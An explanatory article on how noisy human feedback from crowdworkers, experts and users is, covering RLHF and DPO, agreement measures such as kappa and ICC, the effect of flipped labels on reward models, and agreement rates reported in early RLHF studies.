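# Crowdworkers, experts and users as sources of human feedback: how noisy each is and what that does to trained models

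## Three ways of collecting human feedback, and what counts as noise

In language model training, human feedback means people's judgments of text a model has produced. A developer shows people a question and one or more of the model's answers, records which answer they prefer or what score they give it, and uses these records to train the model further or evaluate it. The people giving feedback are crowdworkers, experts or users of the product. Companies pay crowdworkers by the task or the hour and don't require a qualification in the subject. They recruit experts, such as doctors, lawyers or programmers, for their professional training. Users judge the answers to their own questions, mostly without pay. All three groups make mistakes, and the mistakes differ between groups.

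### From a judgment to a trained model

A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word of text from the internet, which does not by itself make it good at answering questions. The classic remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) has four steps:

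1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts here.
2. The model produces several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranks between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four contains six comparisons (a prompt, two responses, and a label for the preferred one), and a ranking of nine contains 36.
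3. The developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for the response people would prefer.
4. The language model answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person judges anything at this step.

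The effect was large enough that the contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

Noise enters the model at step 3. The usual choice for fitting rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

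When two responses have equal rewards, a judge is equally likely to prefer either. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The formula therefore allows for inconsistent labels, especially when two responses are close in quality. It has no term for a judge who wasn't paying attention or a group of judges who like the wrong thing, so both kinds of error end up in the fitted rewards.

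Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. In step 4, developers normally subtract a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model, partly because the reward model is only accurate on text like the text people judged. For any reward function, the best model under that penalty has a known form. Turned round, the form gives the reward in terms of the model itself:

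r(response) = β log(π(response) / π_ref(response)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives to the response, and π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives to it. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The developer can apply the remaining formula directly to the language model, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. The update gives most weight to comparisons where the model's current ranking is the opposite of the label. This is efficient when the label is right, but it also gives wrong labels the most weight when the model had ranked the responses correctly.

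Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from imitation of example answers and from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference training mainly affects style and qualities that are hard to measure, and Lambert describes its data as noisier than imitation data. Human labels therefore matter most where no program can check the answer, which is also where a wrong label is hardest to spot.

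### Who judges, and under what conditions

Crowdworkers judge answers to prompts that somebody else wrote, following guidelines on what a good answer looks like. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour, against an average of $31 for AI trainers of all kinds, according to the Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* from Dagens PS. Some workers in the report describe earning as little as 3 euros an hour. Because the company controls what each worker sees, it can slip in gold questions, whose right answer it already knows. It can also show the same comparison twice or give it to several workers, and drop the workers who do badly.

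Experts also judge other people's prompts under guidelines, but they are often asked to write new problems hard enough to make the model fail, and then to correct its answer. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes how brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier place them with the laboratories. Mercor pays $111 an hour on average and advertises $110 to $250 for doctors, Dagens PS reports. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Rates vary widely, though. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's tally, put the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance at $300 on one platform and $24 on another. At the lower rate an "expert" costs no more than a crowdworker, so a buyer may reasonably question what qualifications the label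 implies.

Checking experts is harder than checking crowdworkers, because writing a gold question in tax law requires another tax lawyer. Mercor relies on an AI-conducted interview and on time-tracking software that its contractors must install. Even so, the company has caught some of them using AI to critique the AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. When this happens, the laboratory pays an expert's rate for feedback from an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a person.

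Contractors trained by the laboratory that hires them fall between crowdworkers and experts. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank answers much as the researchers did (with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement), and write careful responses to delicate prompts. Those who passed went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. This gave them practice in applying one laboratory's standard for a good answer, but did not make them experts in the subjects of the prompts. The standard also changed. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when producing training labels, but the instructions for the final evaluations told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person could therefore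 give the same text opposite labels without making a mistake.

Contractors of every kind have to guess what the person behind the prompt wanted, whereas users know what they meant to ask and often know the surrounding facts. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to the same question and asks which is better, and products also collect ratings, surveys and the replies people type next. But nobody gives users guidelines, and they have no obligation to take care. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that the standard checks don't work on users either. The company cannot plant gold questions, because users choose what to ask, and it cannot make anyone judge the same pair twice.

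Cai and Li propose an indirect check. The company draws the two responses from models of different strength and watches how often each user picks the stronger one:

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win among careful judges, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. With p at 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60%, and someone who clicks at random 50%. A rate of 60% could also come from an attentive user comparing two models of nearly equal quality, so the company has to estimate p another way. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons.

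### Noise, bias and genuine disagreement

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she may stop paying rent because her landlord has not fixed the heating. In six tidy paragraphs, the chatbot says yes, cites a statute that does not exist, and urges her to see a lawyer before she acts. Various people then score the response from 1 to 7.

Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same text that should agree, whether they come from one person or several. For example, a crowdworker might give a text a 6 on Monday morning and, having forgotten it, a 4 on Friday night.

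Most of the crowdworkers, meanwhile, score the response too high because it reads well and they cannot tell that the statute is invented. This is bias, which means error in the same direction shared by most of a pool (the people whose labels make up the dataset). Adding a thousand more crowdworkers would make the average score steadier, but it would still be too high.

Two housing lawyers notice the false statute. One gives the response a 3 because its closing advice would probably keep the tenant out of trouble. The other gives it a 1 because tenants in this position can rarely afford a lawyer and need an answer they can use. This is genuine disagreement, which comes from different values, needs or professional views. A developer who averages the two scores is choosing a compromise that neither lawyer holds.

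How much of the variation in a dataset should count as noise depends on the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) arranges tasks on a scale. At one end are things anyone can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document, where a differing answer is wrong. In the middle are patterns that guidelines can define, though some cases remain ambiguous. At the other end are judgments that draw on a person's own beliefs and experience, such as whether a remark is sexist. Kraus and Kroll want developers to keep disagreement about these judgments as information. A chatbot's answer tends to sit at several points on the scale at once. For example, someone rating legal advice may have to check whether a cited statute exists and also judge how cautious the advice should be.

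Strict guidelines can force agreement on the more subjective tasks, but the resulting labels may not match most people's judgment. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who sorted television programmes by violence under rules designed for high agreement. The coders did agree, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Low noise is some evidence of careful work, but annotators can also be consistently wrong.

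### The error equation

The best-known account of noise in human judgment is *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Speaking to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gave the equation at its centre:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average (their standard deviation). Say the tenant's response deserves a 2, and five crowdworkers give it 6, 5, 4, 6 and 4. Their average is 5, so the bias is 3. The scores differ from that average by 1, 0, −1, 1 and −1, so noise² is 0.8. The squared errors against the true score average 9.8, which is bias² (9) plus noise² (0.8).

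For a single judgment, reducing bias² or noise² by the same amount helps equally, and Kahneman suspects that noise is often the larger of the two. That matters a great deal to a defendant who gets one judge. A reward model, however, learns from tens of thousands of labels, and more labels reduce noise but not bias. If the developer averages the five scores above, and their errors are independent, noise² falls from 0.8 to 0.16 while bias² stays at 9.

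The equation also needs a true score to measure error against. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book's caveat that the equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, where a true value is hard to define. For example, with a true score of 2, the two lawyers' scores of 3 and 1 give zero bias and a noise² of 1, although neither lawyer made an error. Noise is easier to measure than bias because it requires only several judgments of the same text, not a right answer. Studies of human feedback can therefore report how far judges agree without knowing whether they are correct.

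Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise further. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates the parts with judges, insurance underwriters and a radiologist, and each has a counterpart in feedback:

- Level noise is variation in how severe people are on average. Some judges hand down longer sentences than others for bank robbery, and some crowdworkers score everything a point higher. In a comparison this drops out, since a generous worker is equally generous to both responses.
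- Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. Two underwriters may be equally strict overall and still price one policy differently. One crowdworker may mark down any answer that tells the user to consult a professional.
- Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Hai-Jew notes how awkward it is to measure, since people who recognise a case tend to repeat their earlier answer.

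If pattern noise covers only the stable part of a person's reactions, the squares add up: noise² = level² + pattern² + occasion². Occasion noise is the safest to call an error, because a person who reverses a judgment for no reason cannot have been right both times. Pattern noise is much harder to call an error. It would include the lawyer's consistent dislike of referrals and a user's sincere preference for the short answers of a weaker model. In its simplest form, the check that Cai and Li propose assumes that the stronger model would win equally often with every attentive user, so it would flag this user as careless. They suggest grouping similar users where that assumption fails.

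### What the evidence has to settle

Before any broker's fee, $10,000 in wages buys 400 hours of crowdwork at $25 an hour, about 90 hours at Mercor's average rate, or 25 hours of a civil rights attorney's time at $400 an hour. Users cost nothing in wages and supply far more labels, but how carefully they label is unknown. The 400 hours of crowdwork may well be the better purchase if most of the error in crowdworkers' labels is noise, but if most of it is bias, the extra labels mainly repeat the same mistake.

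The people who judge which trained model is better also come from a particular pool. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their model mainly with ratings from their contractors, who had also supplied its training labels. They added a second group who had produced no training labels, but it came from the same suppliers, and they acknowledged that the result reflects the preferences stated by a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers. If such a group had missed the invented statute in training, it would probably have missed it in the evaluation too. We therefore need to ask which source of feedback yields labels that train a better model for a given budget, and whether the user who asked, a professional in the subject, or the company that wrote the guidelines should decide what "better" means.

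## How noise is measured and what theory says it does to training

Researchers need at least two judgments of the same text to measure noise. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of texts to which two judges give the same label. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. The computational linguist Artstein gives the example of annotators searching a 19,000-word text for passages about renamed genes, which make up about 200 words. If two annotators each marked 200 words and had none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text, because both left nearly all of it unmarked. Agreement can be inflated in the same way when people screen chatbot answers for something rare, such as dangerous medical advice.

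### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement two judges reach with the agreement they would reach by labelling at random, each using the labels as often as before:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two crowdworkers, Ana and Ben, who both judge the same 100 comparisons:

| | Ben prefers the first response | Ben prefers the second | Total |
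|---|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers the first response | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Ana prefers the second | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

Ana and Ben agree on 38 + 35 = 73 comparisons. Ana picks the first response 50% of the time and Ben 53%, so chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.53 + 0.50 × 0.47 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, a little under half the distance from chance to perfect agreement. For the two gene annotators, kappa is about −0.01.

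Kappa values from different tasks are hard to compare, because kappa still depends on how common each label is. Suppose 5% of responses are dangerous, and two people each classify 95% of responses correctly, making their mistakes independently. They agree on about 90% of responses, but their kappa is only 0.45, slightly below Ana and Ben's. On a popular verbal scale, anything from 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement, but the scale's inventors chose the boundaries by personal opinion.

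Cohen's kappa also needs two judges who have labelled the same texts. In a crowdwork project, hundreds of people may each label a different handful. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of judges and with missing labels:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can also count large disagreements more heavily. If the developer weights disagreements by squared distance, a 6 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 6 against a 2 counts as 16. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that such weighted measures may suit many annotation tasks better than kappa, but that the weights make the result even harder to interpret.

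For numerical scores, many studies report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts. Let T be the variance between texts, J the variance in how severe the judges are on average (level noise), and E the variance left over. There are two common versions:

ICC for absolute agreement = T / (T + J + E)

ICC for consistency = T / (T + E)

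With T = 2, J = 0.5 and E = 1, absolute agreement is 0.57 and consistency is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a consistency value above the agreement value indicates systematic differences between judges. They call these differences bias, meaning that one judge scores higher than another. Neither ICC detects an error that all the judges share, such as trusting the tenant's invented statute.

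Some studies report the ICC of the judges' average score instead of a single judge's, and the average's ICC is always higher. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model responses. Their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, and the ICC for the average of all nine was 0.996. Both numbers are high, so the choice hardly matters here, but nine judges whose scores correlated at only 0.5 would still have an averaged ICC of about 0.9. A developer who plans to buy one label per text needs the figure for a single judge.

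### The same judge twice

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some of the pairs again with the order reversed, and every new rating was within one point of the old one. This is a lenient standard, since two ratings picked at random from a five-point scale are within one point of each other 52% of the time. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses, a kind of gold question, and the annotators gave 46 of 48 the top similarity score. That is better evidence of attention, though noticing that two texts are identical is easier than deciding which of two different ones is better.

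Repeat judgments help separate occasion noise from stable differences between people. If Ana agrees with herself 95% of the time and with Ben 73% of the time, most of their disagreement comes from lasting differences, such as in their standards or knowledge, and asking Ana again will not remove it.

A stable judgment can still be wrong. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 each annotated the same 50 research papers twice. The model reproduced its own annotations more closely than the people did theirs, but the paper warns that a model can repeat the same systematic error every time. Similarly, a crowdworker who trusts every cited statute would pass a repeat test while making the same mistake each time.

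### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, agreement does tell us how often judges are right. Say that every comparison has one correct label, and each of two judges finds it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

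p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Ana and Ben agree on 73% of comparisons, which implies that each is right about 84% of the time. Two people who agree on only 63%, and so disagree on more than a third, would each still be right about 75% of the time.

The formula depends on several assumptions, any of which may fail:

- Each comparison has one correct label. Psychiatrists who disagree because they hold different clinical views break this assumption, and the formula counts their disagreement as error.
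- The judges err independently. If both believe in the invented statute, they agree and are both wrong, so the estimate of p comes out too high.
- All comparisons are equally hard. If judges are always right on half the comparisons and guess on the other half, they agree 75% of the time. The formula then puts their accuracy at 85%, when it is really 75%.
- The judges are equally good. One who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 70% of the time agree on 68% of comparisons. The formula gives 80%, slightly below their true average of 82.5%.
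- Judges do better than chance. Agreement of 73% fits an accuracy of 16% equally well.

Shared errors and uneven difficulty are both likely when people judge chatbot answers, so the formula probably makes most pools of crowdworkers look more accurate than they are. It is still useful for estimating the effect of random error alone.

### What random flips do to a reward model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, even careful judges sometimes prefer the lower-reward response, most often when the reward gap is small. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels from this model, and 33.6% of them favored the lower-reward response, although the simulation contained no careless judges.

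Careless mistakes come on top of this. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same probability ε of being reversed, whatever the text. If careful judges would prefer response A with probability q, the recorded label favours A either because the judge preferred A and the label survived, or because the judge preferred B and the label flipped:

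P(label favours A) = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what has happened. The distance between q and a coin toss has shrunk by a factor of 1 − 2ε. As long as ε is below one half, the response that careful judges prefer still wins most of the labels, and a pair with a larger q still has a larger recorded share. The order of the responses therefore survives, but it takes more labels to see it:

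| Flip rate | Recorded share when q is 95% | Recorded share when q is 55% | Labels needed for near-ties, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 55% | 1 |
| 10% | 86% | 54% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 77% | 53% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 68% | 52% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 59% | 51% | 25 |

The last column is 1 / (1 − 2ε)² because the random error in a share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the share's distance from 50% quadruples the number of labels needed. For the pair with q at 55%, about 400 labels put the recorded majority two standard errors away from an even split when there are no flips. The number rises to about 625 with 10% flips and about 2,500 with 30% flips.

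A label with a 30% flip rate is worth about a quarter of a label with a 10% flip rate, so it is better value only if it costs less than a quarter as much. At $25 an hour for a crowdworker and Mercor's average of $111 for an expert, the crowdworker would be slightly better value if the two had these flip rates, worked equally fast and made only random errors.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor for training a whole model. They modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, by subtracting a share of the loss for the reversed label. The share is proportional to the flip rate ε, so the effect of flipped labels cancels out on average. This version needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO on clean data. The proof assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, that a simple log-linear formula describes the model, and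 that the training responses cover the relevant range well. It compares upper bounds on the error, so the factor gives only a rough scale for any particular model.

At a flip rate of exactly 50%, the labels contain no information. Above that, the model learns the reverse of what careful judges want. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) shows that the expected errors at flip rates ε and 1 − ε add up to 1. A model therefore learns the wrong preference from labels that are 70% wrong as effectively as it learns the right one from labels that are 70% right.

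Even when fewer than half of the labels are flipped, the flips distort the sizes of the rewards. With 30% flips and a true reward gap of 3, the higher-reward response wins 68% of the recorded comparisons, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit estimates the gap as about 0.76. A true gap of 1 becomes about 0.37, so the ratio between the two gaps falls from three to about two. This distortion affects the result of RLHF, which weighs reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but it doesn't affect anything that depends only on which response scores higher. One alternative is to train the reward model to classify which response wins. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, reports that this can beat the Bradley–Terry approach when labels are noisy, while keeping responses in the right order.

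The survey also describes a common way to reduce the number of labels needed by asking people about the pairs where the reward model's prediction is least certain. These pairs tend to be near-ties, which require the most labels at each flip rate in the table. A developer who chooses comparisons this way has more reason to pay for careful judges than one who picks them at random.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows how little a single label reveals about whether it was flipped, which makes flipped labels hard to find and discard. When a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test for a flip errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), even if the developer knows the true reward gap d between the two responses. The error rate is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. For close pairs, a flipped label looks the same as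 an honest preference for the slightly worse response. To find every flip in a dataset of n comparisons, the gaps would have to grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. For 10,000 comparisons, the gap would have to be about 9, which is large enough that careful judges would choose the better response more than 99.9% of the time. Real comparisons are seldom that easy, so finding flips reliably takes repeated labels or outside information.

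### Errors that depend on the text

A uniform flip rate describes a judge who occasionally clicks the wrong button, with the same probability on every comparison. It doesn't fit the crowdworkers who liked the answer with the false statute, because they might judge nearly every other answer correctly and all make the same mistake on this one.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, let the error rate vary with the text. They write ρ(x) for the probability that the label of text x is wrong. The quantity that training minimises, known as the loss, then splits into two parts:

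expected loss = average over x of [(1 − ρ(x)) × loss against the correct label + ρ(x) × loss against wrong labels]

A label for text x is wrong with probability ρ(x), so the expected loss is the average of the losses on the correct and wrong labels, weighted by how likely each label is. Training therefore always rewards the model partly for reproducing errors, and does so most on the texts where people err most. With only two possible labels, predicting the wrong one gives the lower expected loss once ρ(x) exceeds one half. If 70% of crowdworkers approve of the answer with the invented statute, a reward model flexible enough to fit the data will also rate it as good.

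An average error rate doesn't show this difference. Two pools of judges could each get 10% of labels wrong. In the first, each judge has a 10% chance of mislabeling any given text. In the second, all the judges label the same nine-tenths of the texts correctly and the remaining tenth incorrectly. More labels will correct the first pool's mistakes but not the second's. Yet two judges from the first pool agree 82% of the time and two from the second agree 100% of the time, so a developer who chose the pool with higher agreement would choose the worse one.

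Errors that follow a pattern also affect the scores of new texts, because the reward model learns the pattern. If judges tend to choose the longer answer when they are unsure, the model learns to reward length. Luo and colleagues simulated this kind of error in a simple linear model, where they measured the angle between the true preference direction and the learned one. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the angle for ordinary DPO was about 22 degrees when labels were flipped at random and about 34 degrees when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, it was about 9 degrees in both designs.

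The same simulations tested the correction for a uniform flip rate that Chowdhury and colleagues had proposed. The correction cut the overall error by about a third for random flips and by about a sixth for flips that followed the feature, mainly by restoring the size of the preference. It left the angle unchanged in both cases, and it accounts only for how often labels are flipped, not for what the flips depend on.

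Estimating the error rate for each text would solve the problem, but the noisy labels alone generally don't contain enough information. If 60% of labels favour a response, the text may be a clear case with many errors or a close call with none. In the follow-up paper *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that the developer has a small set of clean labels, from expert audits or repeated annotation, and use it to estimate the rates for the rest. But repeated annotation produces clean labels only where most of the annotators are right. For the tenant's question, ten more crowdworkers would confirm the mistake, but an audit by a housing lawyer would catch it.

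The follow-up also shows how easily genuine disagreement can be mistaken for noise. One of its examples compares a response that offers practical help with one that offers empathy and reassurance. The researchers note that neither quality always matters more, but they treat the practical response as the true preference and labels favoring the empathetic one as errors. For a user who wanted comfort, correcting for those supposed errors would move the reward model away from the response they wanted.

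Pairwise comparisons are poorly suited to telling disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within each annotator. If 100 people each label one pair and 60 prefer the short answer, perhaps 60 always like short answers and 40 always like long ones, or perhaps all 100 lean slightly towards short ones. The labels look the same either way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify a mixture of annotator types, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. It also notes that people can prefer A over B, B over C and C over A when a different quality decides each comparison. No set of rewards can reproduce such a circle, so a Bradley–Terry fit has to treat part of it as noise.

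A developer can also build knowledge about the annotators into the reward model. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well an annotator's feedback should match their true preferences, given what they know and can check. For example, a crowdworker's label on a point of housing law would count for less than their label on whether the answer was polite. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted reward model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. But the developer has to know beforehand where each pool of annotators is weak.

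### Five cheap labels or one good one

The usual remedy for noisy labels is to buy several for each comparison and take the majority. Suppose that each crowdworker is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Five of them produce a correct majority when three, four or five are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

Five labels thus raise accuracy from 70% to 84%, which is still lower than the 90% accuracy of a single expert label. Matching the expert takes nine crowdworkers. If everyone needs the same time per comparison, nine crowdworkers at $25 an hour cost $225 for the work an expert does in an hour. That is about twice Mercor's average rate, but little more than half the $400 an hour that recruiters advertise for civil rights attorneys.

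Majority voting is not always the best use of five labels, though, because it discards the difference between a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote. By the (1 − 2ε)² measure, a label with 30% flips is worth 0.16 of a clean label, so five of them on different comparisons are worth 0.80. The majority of five such labels on one comparison has a flip rate of 16% and is worth about 0.45, while the expert's label is worth 0.64. If new comparisons cost nothing to produce and all errors are random, a developer learns most by spreading the crowdworkers' labels over different comparisons.

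Suppose the crowdworkers also share a blind spot. All of them pick the wrong response on a tenth of the comparisons, such as those that depend on whether a statute exists, but each is still right 70% of the time on the rest.

| Labels per comparison | Crowd majority, random errors only | Crowd majority, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 9 | 90% | 81% |
| 25 | 98% | 88% |
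| No limit | 100% | 90% |

With the blind spot, the majority can never be right more than 90% of the time. Going from 25 labels to 1,000 raises accuracy by less than two percentage points, and no number of crowdworkers will do better than the one expert. A majority vote of three experts with independent errors would be right 97% of the time. Spreading the labels over more comparisons doesn't help either, because a tenth of the new comparisons will also fall in the blind spot.

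Experts may share blind spots too, for example if they all trained in the same school of thought. Those blind spots would limit how accurate their majority vote could be. How the two sources compare depends on the size of each pool's blind spot, which the accuracy of a single label does not measure.

Agreement statistics would not reveal the blind spot either. With random errors only, two crowdworkers agree on 58% of comparisons. With the blind spot they agree on 62%, because they both give the same wrong answer on every comparison it affects. The agreement-to-accuracy formula would then give each worker an accuracy of 75%, up from 70%, when the true figure has fallen to 63%.

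### Automatic noise estimates for public datasets

Repeat labels are expensive, and many public datasets have only one label per item, so some researchers estimate noise with software. In their paper on optimal transport, Pan and colleagues ran the open-source tool Cleanlab on five datasets for training reward models. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Share flagged |
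|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The table is not a simple ranking of the sources. SHP's labels come from votes on Reddit, and there are better explanations for its flip rate of 47.77% than voters choosing almost at random. Taken literally, that rate would mean that SHP needs about 500 times as many labels as a clean dataset for near-ties, so its 355,456 samples would be worth about 700 clean ones.

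The method Pan and colleagues used needs a label for each response by itself. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF contain scores for individual responses, such as a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4, which the researchers split into two classes, high and low. HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons instead. The appendix describes how the researchers split the scores, but not how they converted the comparisons. The obvious way is to mark the preferred response as good and the rejected one as bad. If they did so, the better of two poor answers would count as good and the worse of two excellent answers as bad. A classifier that saw one answer at a time would contradict many of these labels, even though the person who compared the two answers had made no mistake.

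Hard items have a similar effect. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, a classifier has little basis for choosing between them and will often contradict a reasonable label. A dataset with many close calls therefore gets a high noise estimate even if its judges were careful. Luo and colleagues' limit on detecting flipped labels holds even for a developer who knows the true rewards, whereas Cleanlab has only a classifier's estimates of them.

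The estimates can also be too low, because a classifier easily learns errors that follow a pattern and then predicts them instead of flagging them. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and if GPT-4 consistently overrated long answers, the classifier would learn to do the same. Errors from the blind spot in the crowdworker example would also tend to go unflagged if the texts in it had something in common.

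Even for the three datasets with scores, the figures depend on where the researchers separated high scores from low ones. The cutoff is given as the mean in the paper's main text but as the median in its appendix. On a five-point scale, this choice can move a whole group of responses from one class to the other.

Because the estimates for these three datasets are low, Pan and colleagues treat the labels as reliable ground truth and flip some artificially to test SelectiveRM, their method for training on noisy labels. This is reasonable for studying the flips they add, but a low estimate shows only that a classifier could predict the labels, which could still be wrong.

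The estimates for HelpSteer and SHP, both datasets of human judgments, differ by a factor of 13. The datasets also differ in their texts, the question put to the judges and the form of the answer, so the gap cannot be attributed to the judges. A fair comparison of crowdworkers, experts and users would have all three judge the same texts in the same format and check at least some of their answers against facts that don't depend on a vote.

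## How consistent crowdworkers are

In *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues tested whether several cheap labels could replace one expensive expert label. They bought labels for five language tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. When crowdworkers rated the emotions in news headlines, the average of about four workers' ratings was as good as one expert's. Comparing two chatbot answers takes longer than reading a headline, and two careful people may want different things from an answer, so the researchers who developed RLHF had to measure agreement separately for that task.

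### Agreement rates in the early RLHF papers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of several texts. The researchers and the freelance workers from Scale AI made the same choice 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another. These early figures look worse than they are. People guessing among more than two options would agree less than half the time, so the figures are not comparable with rates from two-way comparisons.

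In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), contractors chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data. On summaries from one particular model, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). These ranges overlap, so contractors agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. This is partly because the researchers kept only contractors who agreed with them often enough during training, and explained their own choices on some of the practice items. The researchers also left out comparisons where either judge was indifferent, which probably removed many near-ties and raised all the agreement rates.

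Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

The lowest figure, about 63%, is the agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers on some 320 comparisons, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Most of the crowdworkers' data came from Mechanical Turk. The researchers chose which workers to keep by spot-checking their writing, because they expected good writers to be good judges too. They didn't filter anyone by label quality, and they let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They suspected that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample, because their reward model did several points worse on them than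 on the full test set.

| Study | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors with each other | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors with researchers, one model's summaries | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other, one model's summaries | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened contractors with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened contractors with each other | 77% |
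| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% |

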